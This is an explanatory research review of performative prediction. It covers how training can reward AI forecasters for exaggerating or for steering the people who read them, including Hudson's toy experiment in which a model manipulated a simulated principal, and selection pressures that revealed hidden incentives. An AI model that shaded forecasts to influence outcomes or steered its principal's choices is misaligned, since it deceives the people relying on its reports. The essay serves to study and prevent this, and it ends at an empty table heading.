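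Under the quadratic rule, the expected regret in a round is (P − f(P))², the squared difference between the forecast P and the probability f(P) that results from it. Average regret per round therefore goes to zero if and only if the forecasts become accurate on average. Treutlein and Hudson prove the same equivalence for any strictly proper rule, assuming continuity and bounded variance. The forecasts need not converge, and could keep moving between several fixed points.

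A "no-regret" guarantee can favour honesty or exaggeration, depending on how regret is defined. Jagadeesan and colleagues' 2022 definition scores each alternative forecast on the outcomes it would itself have caused. By that definition, a forecaster in the worked example who always says 0.70 has regret of 0.005 per round, and one who always says 0.80 has none. By Treutlein and Hudson's definition, 0.70 has none and 0.80 has 0.0056.

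Armstrong's backwards-facing oracle, proposed in 2018, trains each new forecast on the average loss over all past rounds. Treutlein and Hudson prove that if its forecasts converge to a value p∗ strictly between 0 and 1, and f is continuous, then p∗ is a fixed point. Once the forecasts have settled near p∗, new outcomes happen with probability close to f(p∗) and eventually outnumber the old ones. The average loss is then lowest at f(p∗), so training would move the forecast away from p∗ unless p∗ = f(p∗). Convergence is slow because the average includes the whole record. If the oracle announced the event's frequency to date in the worked example, ten times as many rounds would reduce its expected distance from 0.70 by a factor of about 5.6. The gradient steps in the table reduce the distance by that factor in eleven rounds.

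The stylised epidemic, in which any forecast above one half prevents the infections, has no fixed point. Full retraining makes the forecast alternate between 0 and 1, while gradient steps keep it hovering around one half. *The Stability of Online Algorithms in Performative Prediction* (2026) offers a substitute for a fixed point that requires no assumptions about how the data respond. If a learning algorithm has low regret, a random choice among all the models it has released is stable as a mixture. In the epidemic, some forecasts would be just under one half and some just over, so infections would spread about half the time and a forecast near 50% would be right on average.

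This is weaker than honesty. Anyone who knows the authorities' rule can tell from a forecast of 49% that infections will certainly spread. The approach also takes many releases, and *Stabilizing Performative Feedback Loops with Minimal Model Deployments* (2026) aims to reduce that number.

### Which fixed point training finds

In the bank-run example, the response function is

f(p) = p − 1.5(p − 0.1)(p − 0.6)(p − 0.9)

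and its slopes at the fixed points of 0.1, 0.6 and 0.9 are 0.4, 1.225 and 0.64. The slope at 0.6 exceeds 1, so training cannot rest there. With a learning rate of 0.1, a small deviation from 0.6 grows by 4.5% per step. On average, a forecast that starts below 0.6 falls or rises to 0.1, and one that starts above 0.6 ends at 0.9. The expert would announce a certain run wherever it started.

The network's starting forecast has little to do with this bank. A network with small random weights typically starts near 0.5 and would drift towards 0.1. One first trained on records of a banking panic might start above 0.6 and drift towards 0.9.

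Chance can outweigh the starting point if the steps are large. At a learning rate of 0.1, bank runs on each of the first four days would move a forecast from 0.1 to 0.63, past the dividing line. This has a probability of about 0.5%. If the forecast started at 0.9, there would be about a 2.6% chance of no run on the first two days, which would lower it to 0.58. Proofs for sampled outcomes usually use a learning rate that shrinks over time, which makes such jumps rarer.

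Both resting points are honest forecasts, but at 0.9 the bank will probably fail, and it will fail because people read the forecast. The quadratic rule gives both an expected score of 0.91, and the logarithmic rule also scores them equally. Checking the newspaper's accuracy would not distinguish them either.

Treutlein and Hudson still see advantages in the stop-gradient, because the principal receives accurate information and the oracle doesn't select among fixed points to serve a goal of its own. But they consider oracles safest when they predict only what they cannot influence, since the search for a fixed point can itself change the world for the worse. Oesterheld and colleagues suggest that a principal could consult a fixed-point forecaster only where there is a single, desirable fixed point. This advice is sensible, but checking that the condition holds requires knowledge of f, which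 the principal lacks in their setting.

### From one forecast to a network

So far the forecast itself has been the number that training adjusts. A network has weights, and each change to a weight may alter its forecasts on many questions. For weights θ and forecasts pₓ(θ) on questions x, the average step is the sum over questions of

g′(pₓ)(fₓ − pₓ)∇pₓ(θ)

where fₓ is the true probability for question x after the forecasts are out. The program still holds every outcome fixed, so the influence term is missing for a network too, however large it is, and even if a forecast on one question affects the outcome of another.

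Where training ends is less certain, because it can stop wherever this sum is zero. If a network can adjust each forecast separately, the sum is zero only when every forecast is accurate, but a less flexible network can let errors cancel. Suppose it must give the same answer to two questions, one from the worked example and one whose event always has probability 0.30. It would settle at 0.47 on both, but the first event would then happen 64% of the time, so neither forecast would be a fixed point.

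The best-known convergence theorem, by Perdomo and colleagues, doesn't cover neural networks, because a network's loss is not convex in its weights. The theorem requires the loss to be strongly convex in the parameters, meaning that it curves upwards everywhere at a rate of at least γ. It also requires that the loss's gradient change at a rate of at most β and that the data shift by at most ε for each unit of change in the parameters. Under these assumptions, each round of retraining brings any two models closer together if εβ/γ is below 1. Dropping any of the assumptions can prevent convergence. In one of the paper's counterexamples, the loss is linear in the parameter, and retraining alternates between 1 and −1 forever although 0 is stable.

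Mofakhami, Mitliagkas and Gidel (2023), in *Performative Prediction with Neural Networks*, replace this condition with convexity in the predictions, which the squared loss satisfies for any network. But they also assume that the data respond more smoothly to the predictions, so that changing the predictions cannot produce data that previously had zero probability. If the predictions influence the data weakly enough, retraining a network brings its predictions close to a unique stable solution. The better the network can approximate the true probabilities, the closer they get.

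"Performative Prediction with Neural Networks" proves that repeated retraining converges under certain conditions, and tests this on credit data. The network had a single hidden layer of six units, and simulated applicants changed some of their details when they were likely to be rejected. Retraining converged in the settings where the theorem guarantees it. But the theorem assumes that each round of training finds the exact minimum of a non-convex loss, and the experiment only approximated this by running gradient descent until the loss stopped changing.

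Li and Wai (2024), in *Stochastic Optimization Schemes for Performative Prediction with Nonconvex Loss*, come closer to ordinary training by analysing single gradient steps on sampled data. They point out that the average step may not be the gradient of any function, a difficulty specific to this setting. This cannot happen with a single forecast, but when several forecasts affect one another's outcomes unequally, there may be no quantity that training steadily lowers, and the usual proof that gradient descent converges no longer applies.

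Li and Wai prove that the average gradient, with the data held fixed, becomes small. It may not reach zero, and the bound on its remaining size grows with the strength of the influence and the noise in the samples. Releasing the model less often reduces the remaining gradient. In their test, a network with 3,421 parameters classified emails while simulated spammers adapted to it, and training came close to such a resting point at each of three strengths of influence. Reaching a resting point of this kind is a weaker result than reaching a stable model, because a small gradient may only mean that no small change to the weights would help.

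The newer work has not closed this gap. The 2026 guarantee for mixtures of retrained models requires no conditions on how outcomes respond to forecasts, but it still assumes a strongly convex loss. Hardt avoids the problem by working with predictions and assuming that each round of training fits its data perfectly. Under that assumption, if a share λ of a language model's training text comes from its predecessor and the rest from a fixed human source, each round multiplies the model's distance from the human source by λ. When 90% of the text is generated, about 35% of the original distance remains after ten rounds. If all of it is generated, every model is a fixed point, so training does not move it towards the human source.

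Even a complete convergence theorem would describe only the forecasts that training adjusts. For other forecasts, Treutlein and Hudson caution that "the learned model may be optimizing a different objective". A network could settle at 0.70 on the training questions because it learned to estimate frequencies, or because it learned another procedure that gives the same answers on those questions. The average gradient is zero either way, so training would not distinguish the two.

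## Training methods that reward influence over the outcome

Ordinary training differentiates each score with the outcome held fixed, which leaves out the influence term. This doesn't work for a language model that reasons in text and then writes "70%", because the written number has no derivative. A small change to the weights changes only how likely the model is to write it. Developers therefore usually train such forecasters by reinforcement learning, which can also reinforce a forecast for making its own outcome easier to predict. The forecaster can then learn to exaggerate as the expert does.

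### Reinforcing the forecasts that scored well

A policy is the probability distribution from which a model samples its outputs. Let π(p) be the probability that the model announces the forecast p. In REINFORCE, the simplest policy-gradient method, the model samples a forecast p, the event happens with probability f(p), and the program moves the weights in the direction S(p, y)∇log π(p). The score enters as a plain number. The average update is

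Σ π(p) S(p, f(p)) ∇log π(p) = ∇ Σ π(p) S(p, f(p))

The right-hand side is the gradient of the expert's objective, averaged over the forecasts the model might announce. The program does not need a formula for f, because each forecast's average score reflects the outcomes that followed it.

In the worked example, the expected quadratic score simplifies to

S(p, f(p)) = 0.795 − 0.5(p − 0.8)²

If the model samples its forecasts from a normal distribution with mean m, the average update to m is proportional to 0.8 − m. Training therefore ends near 0.80, the expert's report, rather than at the honest 0.70. Treutlein and Hudson say more generally that policy gradients on S(p, f(p)) lead to the performative optimum.

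The incentive to forecast 0.80 is weak, though. A forecast of 0.80 scores only 0.005 more on average than one of 0.70, while single scores have standard deviations of about 0.27 and 0.18 respectively. A model would have to announce each forecast about 17,000 times before the gap reached twice its standard error. The advantage is much easier to learn when forecasts influence the outcome more strongly. In the bank-run example, announcing that a run is certain scores 0.036 more than the honest forecast of 10%, and about 340 announcements of each would be enough.

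### Learning what each forecast earns

A program can also keep a table with an estimated value for every possible forecast, announce forecasts at random, and set each forecast's value to the average score that followed it. The table's value for a forecast p then approaches S(p, f(p)). In the worked example the highest value is at 0.80, so a program that announces the highest-valued forecast becomes an exaggerator. Treutlein and Hudson also describe this case, with a learned function in place of the table.

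A third method is to estimate the response function from past forecasts and outcomes, and then differentiate the score through the estimate. This restores the influence term and needs less data. Announcing 0.65 and 0.75 about 2,700 times each would distinguish the slope of 0.25 from zero at two standard errors. But the forecast the program announces is sensitive to errors in the estimated slope. If the program has the right fixed point, it will announce 0.93 when it estimates the slope as 0.35, and 0.74 when it estimates the slope as 0.15.

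Some researchers want this behaviour. Earlier work used repeated retraining to reach stable policies. *Achieve Performatively Optimal Policy for Performative Reinforcement Learning* (2025) calls those policies suboptimal and looks for an algorithm that reaches the performative optimum. That aim is reasonable when a policy's reward measures what its designers want, but a forecaster's score can rise while its forecasts become less honest.

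In a toy experiment in *Joint Scoring Rules*, Hudson (2024) trained a model to forecast the results of eight possible actions. A simulated principal chose among the actions, favouring those whose forecasts it liked best. Hudson deliberately differentiated the log score through the principal's choice, so the gradient rewarded the model for influencing which action was chosen. The model's forecasts for the chosen actions became more accurate than under any other training method tested, because the model steered the principal towards actions with predictable results. Its accuracy across all eight actions rose at first and then fell sharply. The principal's utility stopped improving at about the same time, and at a lower level than under the other methods.

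Hudson found that the manipulation compounded during training. If the model had a poor forecast for some action, the easiest way to raise its score was to make the principal avoid that action, which left little training pressure to improve the forecast. Blocking the gradient through the principal's choice later in training reduced the manipulation.

### Readers who respond to the forecaster's habits

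All of this assumes that readers respond to the forecast number itself. If they respond instead to what they know about the forecaster, some of the same training methods lead to honest forecasts.

*Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies learners whose rewards depend directly on their policy as well as on their actions. In one example, other drivers bully a self-driving car that they know to be cautious, so the result of a cautious manoeuvre depends on how the car usually drives.

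One theorem applies to learners that assign values to actions. If such a learner comes to choose only its highest-valued actions, its values become accurate, and its policy converges, then the final policy must be ratifiable. A policy is ratifiable if every action it takes has the highest expected reward, given that the learner follows that policy.

A ratifiable policy can be bad. In Newcomb's problem, an agent may take an opaque box alone or together with a transparent box that contains a small prize. A predictor has filled the opaque box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the transparent one. In Bell and colleagues' version, always taking only the opaque box earns 10 and always taking both earns 5. But under any fixed policy, taking both boxes earns 5 more than taking only the opaque box. The only ratifiable policy is to take both, so a value learner that converges ends up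 with 5.

In forecasting, the ratifiable policy is the honest one. Suppose readers in the worked example ignore today's number and react to the model's average forecast m, so that the event happens with probability f(m). No single announcement changes that probability, so the best one is f(m). The only ratifiable policy is to announce 0.70. REINFORCE would also settle there, because a sampled forecast no longer affects the outcome that scores it. (Bell and colleagues leave policy-gradient methods in general to later work.)

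Training is not guaranteed to converge. Bell and colleagues describe a man who must choose between two cities while Death, who can predict his policy, waits in the one he is more likely to choose. The only ratifiable policy is to choose each city half the time. A learner that nearly always takes its highest-valued action never follows that policy, so it never converges. Authorities who reliably prevent whatever a model habitually forecasts would create a similar problem.

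The result does not cover learners that assign values to whole policies. Earlier work that Bell and colleagues cite usually finds that these learners converge to the policy with the highest expected reward. In the forecasting example, that policy is to announce 0.80, even if readers react only to habits. Selecting among whole models by their scores works the same way.

### Selection among whole models

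Hudson lists four ways in which a model could come to exploit its influence although nobody deliberately ran a gradient through the outcome:

- The model might have learned to search among possible forecasts for the one with the highest expected score.
- Something other than gradient descent might select among models, such as an outer training loop or economic competition.
- A model trained only on historical data might generalise badly once it knows that it can influence events.
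- Developers might build powerful models by some process that doesn't use gradient updates.

Learned search and generalisation concern what the model has come to aim at, which is a separate question from what training rewards. Whether the last route rewards influence over the outcome depends on what the process selects for. For instance, a process that mutated forecasters and kept the highest scorers would favour a forecast of 0.80 over one of 0.70 if each candidate had its own readers.

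The evidence on selection comes mainly from an early paper, *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, in which Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020) asked when a learner improves its score by changing the data it later receives. They call an incentive "hidden" if the learner behaves as though it were absent, and "revealed" if the learner would learn to act on it given enough capacity and experience.

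One test of this used population-based training, in which many models learn in parallel. After each interval, the program replaces the worst-scoring fifth of the models with copies of the best fifth and randomly changes settings such as the learning rate. Gradient descent within each model stays the same.

The first test was a prediction task. In each round, a model guesses two random numbers, both with mean zero. Its loss is the squared error, so the best guess for that round is zero for both. But if it guesses more than 0.5 for the second number, the first number will be exactly zero in the next round. Such a guess adds at least 0.25 to the expected loss in the current round, but removes the loss due to uncertainty about the first number in the next. Models trained by gradient descent alone almost never exploited this. Population-based training often produced models that did, provided the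 population was large and the intervals were short.

In the second test, the model played a prisoner's dilemma against its own previous move. Defecting gains half a point now but loses a full point in the next round. Models trained with REINFORCE alone, set to count only the current reward, learned to defect, as intended. When population-based training was added as an outer loop, many models learned to cooperate with their future selves.

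To find the cause, Krueger and colleagues replaced the outer loop with one that used REINFORCE to maximise the total reward over an interval. Models then cooperated only if the interval was longer than one round, which suggests that the outer loop's longer horizon was the cause. Population-based training, however, produced cooperation even with intervals of a single round. Their explanation is that a model that cooperates now probably cooperated in the last round too, which raises its current score.

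The same correlation appeared in Q-learning, a standard method for learning the values of actions, without any outer loop. In 10 of 30 runs, a Q-learner that counted only current rewards kept cooperating most of the time. This happened only when it started with a made-up memory of a bad result from defection and with cooperation as its previous move; otherwise it always learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues' third experiment simulated a news recommender with ten types of user and ten types of article. A small network predicted which article a user would click, and the site used those predictions to choose the top article. Seeing an article raised the user's interest in similar ones, and users who liked what they saw were more likely to return. The researchers ran 20 trials with 20 networks each, with and without selecting networks by accuracy every ten steps. In this experiment, the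 outer loop only copied networks and did not tune any settings.

Selection made the networks accurate sooner. It also made users' interests change faster and further, and made the user base shift faster. After a few hundred steps, the users were typically all of one type. Among networks with accuracy below 60%, users changed less with selection than with ordinary training. Selection was linked to greater change only above that level, apparently because the weaker networks couldn't exploit the incentive.

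As a remedy, Krueger and colleagues proposed context swapping, which moves each model to a different copy of the environment after every step. If a model does worse in one round to make the next easier, a rival gets the benefit. In the two small tests, swapping reduced this behaviour to nearly the level of ordinary training, although cooperation still reached 20% in the smallest populations with the shortest intervals. With swapping, no Q-learner cooperated most of the time. Context swapping did not work in the recommender, where it had no significant effect on the change in users when combined with selection and mainly slowed learning without it. Krueger and colleagues think the copies had become too different for a model to move usefully between them.

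These were toy environments built to reward influence. They show that adding selection can change behaviour without changing the loss, but not how often this happens in large systems. Later discussions add more argument than evidence. Treutlein and Hudson note that a search that compares training settings by total loss during an episode would favour algorithms that optimise S(p, f(p)).

### Competition over the same outcome

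Economic competition has different effects depending on whether competitors forecast the same events. Suppose a newspaper chain tries two models in separate towns, each with a bank like the one in the example, and keeps the model with the better record. After about 340 towns each, that will probably be the model that always announces a run. If both models instead forecast the same banks, both gain from an easier outcome, so the chain learns only which model was closer to the truth.

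Treutlein and Hudson analyse a simple prediction market of this second kind. The market's forecast is the average of the traders' reports, weighted by their capital, and the outcome depends on that forecast. Each trader wants a high score for its own report, as the expert does. A trader with weight w has only a fraction w of the market's influence on the outcome, and its maximum error shrinks in proportion. In the worked example, a single trader reports 0.80, four traders with equal capital report about 0.718, and ten report about 0.707.

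One dominant trader can still distort the market. The small traders' reports are then more accurate than the market's forecast, so a reader would do better to rely on those reports. But if everyone relied on them, the outcome would no longer depend on the market's forecast, and the analysis would no longer apply.

### Forecasters trained on resolved questions

Developers who trained language models as forecasters in 2025 and 2026 used methods that can reward influence, but mostly on questions whose outcomes the models could not affect. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* used 10,000 resolved questions from Polymarket, a betting site, and later added 100,000 generated ones. For each Polymarket question, the researchers picked a random date while the question was open and gave the model headlines from before that date. The model saw each question once, in chronological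 order. The outcomes were already settled, so f was constant.

The same holds for several similar projects. In *Scaling Open-Ended Reasoning to Predict the Future*, Chandak, Goel and colleagues (2025) generated their training questions from daily news reports. Thinking Machines' *Training LLMs to Predict World Events* presents work by the forecasting company Mantic. According to *FutureWorld*, Mantic trained a 120-billion-parameter model on about 10,000 resolved questions.

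In *Do Your Own Research* (Afifi, Kiulian and colleagues, 2026), the model also searched the web during training, with filters to keep out anything published after the question's cutoff date. It learned to make fewer searches, 2.25 per attempt instead of 3.8, and its calibration improved by 30–40%. Training changed how the model gathered evidence, but its searches couldn't affect the outcomes because the events had already happened.

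But a flat response function doesn't guarantee honest forecasts, because the training method can distort a proper score. Several of these projects use GRPO (group relative policy optimisation), which samples multiple answers to a question and reinforces those that scored above the group's average. The standard version also divides each score's difference from that average by the standard deviation of the group's scores.

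If the sampled forecasts lie close together, this division makes every outcome push the forecast by the same amount. Under the Brier score, a forecast of 70% should move up in proportion to 0.3 when the event happens and down in proportion to 0.7 when it doesn't, so the pushes balance if the event happens 70% of the time. With equal pushes, the upward ones outweigh the downward ones whenever the event is more likely than not, and the forecast drifts to 100%.

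*Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* reports overconfidence of this kind. With the division, 39.3% of the model's forecasts were within ten percentage points of 0 or 1, compared with 7.9% without it. The theorem about proper scoring rules applies to the first model's reward but not to its training.

### Publishing forecasts during training

Every evening, the agents in *FutureWorld* forecast about 500 events due to resolve the next day, and a day later the system retrieves the outcomes and updates the model. The system only stores the forecasts until then, so the response function is flat unless someone publishes them.

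How much a published forecast would influence the outcome depends on the question. One example in *FutureWorld* is whether the highest temperature in Dallas will fall between 84 and 85°F, which no forecast will affect. Another is which words Google will use on its next earnings call. A handful of people decide that, and they can read forecasts. The Polymarket questions included one on whether Donald Trump would say "Ukraine" at least 20 times at a press conference.

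Even on such questions, whether training rewards influence depends on the baseline that programmers subtract from each score before the update, normally to reduce noise. Subtracting a baseline is known to leave the average update unchanged, provided that the baseline doesn't depend on the sampled answer. The group average in GRPO violates this condition when forecasts have influence. An event happens only once, so all the forecasts sampled for a question are scored against the same outcome. The forecast that readers see affects that outcome, and therefore every score in the group average.

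Suppose the model samples four forecasts around a mean m, and the newspaper publishes one of them at random. With a fixed baseline, the average update to m follows

2(f(m) − m) + ¼f′(m)(2m − 1)

The second term is the expert's influence term at a quarter of its strength, because each sample has a one in four chance of being published. Subtracting the group's average score instead removes this term. If the published forecast makes the event easier to predict, all four scores rise by about the same amount, and the subtraction cancels the rise. The remaining score differences depend on which samples were closest to the outcome. Hudson proposes this kind of relative scoring for this purpose, with competing experts.

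The table gives the resting points in the worked example, without the division by the standard deviation.

| What readers see | What the program subtracts from each score | Resting point |
|---|---|---|
| Every sample, each followed by its own outcome | A fixed baseline or the group's average | 0.800 |
| One of four samples | A fixed baseline | 0.718 |
| One of four samples | The group's average | 0.700 |
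| The forecast of a separately released, regularly updated copy | Either | 0.700 |

The cancellation is exact here because the response is a straight line and the samples follow a normal distribution. Otherwise it is approximate and works best when the samples lie close together. The method in the first row would need a simulation or many similar events, since real events can't be rerun for each sample. In the last row, the samples used for training stay private, so none of them is rewarded for influencing readers.

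*FutureWorld* samples four forecasts per question and uses GRPO, so publishing one of the four would probably not teach its models to exploit their readers. *Outcome-based Reinforcement Learning to Predict the Future* got its best results from a method it describes as using a learned baseline. If that baseline were a prediction made before the outcome was known, publishing one of four forecasts would reward influence at a quarter of full strength.

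The incentive could also return through the choice of which model to release. A developer who ran several versions on separate sets of questions and released the one with the best live record would be selecting among whole models, whatever baseline each had used. At *FutureWorld*'s pace of 500 questions a day, it would take more than two months to distinguish a version that announces 0.70 from one that announces 0.80 by score, even if every question resembled the worked example, but only two days if the questions resembled the bank run.

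## Predictions that are never scored

The training methods described so far compare every forecast with an outcome. This is impossible when a principal asks what would happen after each of several actions, because the principal can observe only the result of the action it takes. The expert can exploit this by lying about the other actions. A trained model can make the same false report without any incentive to lie, because training never corrects its forecasts for those actions.

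### The decision problem

Asking about each action separately seems to prevent the misreporting in the bank-run example. A published forecast affects a bank through what people do after reading it. If the principal instead asks how likely a run is given each possible action, the forecast can no longer change the probability it describes, so the response function for each action is flat.

This solution works only if the actions are described in detail. Hudson imagines a professor who asks for a forecast about each nearby restaurant without saying what she would order. The forecaster could lead her to order something cheap by predicting that she won't enjoy her meal, so the forecast would still affect the outcome.

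Even with complete descriptions, the forecaster can influence which action the principal takes. Suppose the principal always takes the action with the best forecast, which Othman and Sandholm called the max decision rule in 2010. In one of their examples, which Hudson retells, action 1 succeeds with probability 0.5 and action 2 with probability 0.25. The expert knows these probabilities, and the principal applies the log score to the forecast for the action it takes.

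| Report for action 1 | Report for action 2 | Action taken | Chance of success | Expected log score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (honest) | 0.25 | 1 | 0.50 | −0.693 |
| 0.20 (false) | 0.25 | 2 | 0.25 | −0.562 |

The lie halves the principal's chance of success and raises the expert's score. It also doesn't show up in the expert's record, because it is about an action that the principal never takes. If the principal faced this decision a thousand times, the expert's 25% forecasts would come true about 25% of the time, and the expert would look perfectly calibrated.

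Othman and Sandholm proved that no symmetric scoring rule prevents this under the max rule. A rule is symmetric if relabelling the outcomes leaves the scores unchanged, so a correct forecast of failure earns as much as an equally confident and correct forecast of success. No symmetric rule meets even the modest standard that the principal chooses its best action, and that the expert reports its true belief about that action and gains nothing by lying about the others.

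With two outcomes, the reason is that the honest score G(p) is lowest at one half and rises towards both ends, because G is strictly convex for a strictly proper rule and symmetry makes G(p) equal to G(1 − p). The expert therefore wants the principal to take the action whose chance of success is furthest from one half. If the chances of two actions add up to more than 1, the expert prefers the one more likely to succeed and has no reason to lie. If they add up to less than 1, it prefers the one less likely to succeed. For example, if three actions succeed with probability 0.4, 0.2 and 0.05, the expert would understate the first two to steer the principal to the third.

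Decision markets have a related problem. Experts take turns revising a shared forecast for each action, and each earns the improvement in score over the previous forecast. *Decision Markets With Good Incentives* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2011) describes a manager who will hire one of two developers. The market gives developer A a 60% chance of finishing on time and developer B an 80% chance. An expert believes the right figures are 70% and 80%. If it reports those figures, the manager hires B, whose forecast the expert did not change, and the expert earns nothing. If it reports 70% for A and less than 70% for B, the manager hires A and the expert earns a reward for correcting A's forecast. A lone expert with a symmetric rule would have been honest here, since the two chances add up to 1.5.

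### Remedies for the expert

Chen and colleagues solve the problem by randomising. The principal gives every action some chance of being taken, draws one, and divides the score by the probability of the action drawn. If action a has probability dₐ, forecast pₐ and true chance of success qₐ, the expert expects

Σ dₐ · (1/dₐ) · S(pₐ, qₐ) = Σ S(pₐ, qₐ)

Because the probabilities cancel, the expert's expected payment is the same as if the principal could try every action and score every forecast. The expert therefore gains nothing by influencing the choice and does best by forecasting honestly for every action. In Othman and Sandholm's example, the honest expert's expected payment is now −1.255 and the liar's is −1.479, however rarely the principal takes the worse-looking action.

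Randomising without the division would not be enough. The expert could raise its expected score by reporting just under 0.25 for action 1, unless the principal took the worse-looking action at least 32% of the time.

Chen and colleagues also proved that strict honesty requires the principal to take every action with nonzero probability. Suppose the principal never takes action k, and two experts disagree only about k. Both experts expect the same payment from any given report. Strict honesty would require each expert to expect a higher payment from their own honest report than from the other's, which is impossible.

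This requires large payments. Under a quadratic score between 0 and 1, an expert can earn up to 100 for the forecast about an action with a 1% chance of being chosen, so a principal who can pay no more than 100 cannot let any action's probability fall below 1%. As the smallest probability approaches zero, the principal's worst-case loss grows without limit.

*Securities Based Decision Markets* (2021) notes that the experts do not need to know the decision rule, as long as they trust that it gives every action some chance of being chosen. The principal has the harder task. Hudson objects that people may not know the exact probabilities with which they will act, and often cannot commit to taking a terrible action because a random draw selected it.

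The other classic remedy is to give up symmetry. Oesterheld and Conitzer showed in 2020 that a principal can get its best action by letting the expert choose and paying the expert in proportion to the resulting utility. If success pays 1 and failure pays 0, the expert earns 0.5 on average by choosing action 1 and 0.25 by choosing action 2. *Eliciting Predictions and Recommendations for Decision Making* (Chen, Kash and colleagues, 2014) also shows that a principal who maximises expected value can get an honest recommendation from a single expert without randomising.

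Such a decision scoring rule can also obtain an honest probability that the recommended action will succeed. One example is the reward Damani and colleagues used to train a language model. The action is the model's choice of answer, and it succeeds if the answer is correct.

These rules require the principal to put a value on outcomes, which Hudson considers the hard part of aligning an AI system. They can also fail if an action changes the principal's values or its ability to report honestly how things went. The argument about action k also implies that the rules give the expert no strict incentive to be honest about the actions it did not recommend.

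*Proxy Forecasting to Avoid Stochastic Decision Rules in Decision Markets* (2023) proposes a way to avoid both randomising and paying for utility. The principal has its own evidence about each action and scores every forecast against that evidence. The payment no longer depends on which action the principal takes, so the expert gains nothing by steering the decision. But the expert forecasts the principal's evidence instead of the outcome. If the evidence is right 80% of the time, both for actions that would succeed and for those that would fail, the honest reports in the example are 0.50 and 0.35. A principal who knows the error rate can convert these back to the expert's probabilities for the outcome, 0.50 and 0.25.

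### How a trained model arrives at the liar's report

All these remedies remove an incentive to influence the principal's choice, but a model trained by gradient descent may never have had one. Under the max rule, the choice changes only when a different action's forecast becomes the highest. If the model forecasts 0.20 for action 1 and 0.25 for action 2, raising the first to 0.21 doesn't change the choice. The derivative of the choice with respect to the forecasts is therefore zero almost everywhere, so the score's gradient contains no influence term even if the program differentiates through the principal's decision. Treutlein pointed out in a comment on one of Hudson's proposals that the gradient only improves the forecast for the action the principal currently takes.

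For the same reason, training does not correct forecasts for actions not taken. Under the quadratic rule, the average step is proportional to q − p for the action taken, as before, and zero for the action not taken.

A false forecast of 0.20 could easily come from past records. Suppose action 1 succeeds in 80% of easy cases and 20% of hard ones, and the two kinds are equally common. Earlier principals used it only in hard cases, and their records don't mention difficulty. A model trained on these records would forecast 0.20 for action 1, because that is how often it succeeded in them. Suppose the model also correctly forecasts 0.25 for action 2. A new principal with an ordinary mix of cases would succeed half the time with action 1, but takes action 2 because its forecast is higher. The outcomes keep confirming the forecast of 0.25, but further decisions provide no evidence about the forecast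 of 0.20 because the principal never takes action 1.

The model has now given the principal exactly the same report as the dishonest expert, although doing so brought it no benefit. The record of scored forecasts looks the same in both cases. But a new payment rule can change the expert's report, whereas changing the model's report requires training it on what happens after someone takes action 1.

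Forecasts that are too high tend to correct themselves. If the model forecast 0.90 for action 2, the principal would take that action, and training on the failures would lower the forecast. If the model started at 0.90 for both actions, training would lower whichever forecast was higher until action 1 settled at 0.50, with action 2 stuck just below it. The principal would then choose the better action, but the forecast for action 2 would still be nearly twice the true figure.

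If the training steps are large, the principal may also try action 1 by chance. With a learning rate of 0.1, two failures in a row lower the forecast for action 2 from 0.25 to 0.16, and the principal then tries action 1. With a learning rate of 0.0001, the forecast for action 2 typically differs from 0.25 by only about 0.004, so this practically never happens.

In a network, the two forecasts share weights, so training on action 2 can still change the forecast for action 1. The change might make that forecast more accurate, if the network has learned that the two actions succeed in similar circumstances, or it might make it less accurate. In either case, training does not compare the new forecast with an outcome of action 1.

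### When training does reward the lie

Treutlein's argument depends on small changes to the forecast. Reinforcement learning samples different forecasts and compares their scores, so some samples may fall on the far side of the jump. Suppose a program samples the forecast for action 1 from a normal distribution initially centred on the honest forecast of 0.50, keeps the forecast for action 2 at 0.25, and applies REINFORCE with the quadratic score. A sample below 0.25 makes the principal take action 2 and scores 0.81 on average, while a sample above 0.25 scores at most 0.75 on average.

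If the samples have a standard deviation of 0.1, few of them fall below 0.25, and the centre settles near 0.48. With a standard deviation of 0.2, many more do, and the centre keeps falling until the principal hardly ever takes action 1. Training then produces the same false report that the expert would give.

The jump also disappears if the principal's choice probabilities change smoothly with the forecasts. In Hudson's toy experiment, the simulated principal used a softmax, which raises an action's probability gradually as its forecast improves. A small change in a forecast therefore changed the probabilities slightly, and the gradient could train the model to steer the choice. The softmax also gave every action a nonzero probability, as Chen and colleagues require, but the training didn't divide the scores by those probabilities, so the incentive to steer remained.

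### Commitment and sampling

For the expert, randomising works as a threat. If the principal commits to taking action 1 with probability 10⁻⁴⁰ and multiplying the resulting score by 10⁴⁰, the expert still expects to lose 0.223 by understating action 1. The principal will almost certainly never have to carry out the threat. The expert only has to believe it and care about expected score so literally that a huge score makes up for a tiny chance of receiving it.

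A trained model's weights change only in response to what happens in training. A system that had made a billion decisions a second since the Big Bang would have made about 4 × 10²⁶ decisions, and the chance that it had ever taken action 1 would be about 4 in 100 trillion. Training with this commitment would therefore almost certainly be identical to training without it.

A commenter on the forum LessWrong raised this objection after Hudson argued that people could not credibly commit to taking catastrophic actions at random. The commenter replied that commitment matters only if the AI optimises its training objective "in some deep sense", which the commenter found implausible. The commenter held that exploration works because the principal often takes such actions during training, which selects for models that forecast them well. On this view, an exploration rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ would achieve nothing.

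Hudson largely agreed. Training might teach a model that people will not choose an action it predicts will destroy the world, which would lead to dishonest predictions. But Hudson thought it somewhat more plausible than the commenter did that training would produce a model that pursues the training objective or something close to it.

The commenter has the stronger argument about what training can teach. Even if training produced a score-maximiser, at a rate of 10⁻⁴⁰ the training would include no case in which lying about action 1 was penalised. A score-maximiser that took the remote penalty into account would report honestly and score −0.693 on average, while one that ignored it would lie and score −0.562. Training that selected for high scores would therefore favour the liar. An honest score-maximiser would have to learn about the commitment in some other way and believe it, even though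 lying had always scored better in training.

The two kinds of forecaster also need different parts of Chen and colleagues' remedy. The expert needs the division by probability but hardly any sampling. A model that can adjust each forecast separately needs the sampling but not the division. If the principal takes action 1 with probability ε and the program treats the choice as fixed, the average step for its forecast is

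2ε(q₁ − p₁)

The average step is small when ε is small, but it is zero only at the true probability. Dividing by ε restores the average size by making each rare step much larger. With ε at 1% and a learning rate of 0.1, a single success would raise a forecast of 0.20 by 16, even though a probability cannot exceed 1. The developer would have to lower the learning rate to compensate, so dividing by ε would not reduce the amount of data needed.

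### How much data exploration takes

The exploration rate is the chance that the principal takes the worse-looking action. The table shows the average number of decisions needed for the principal to take that action a given number of times.

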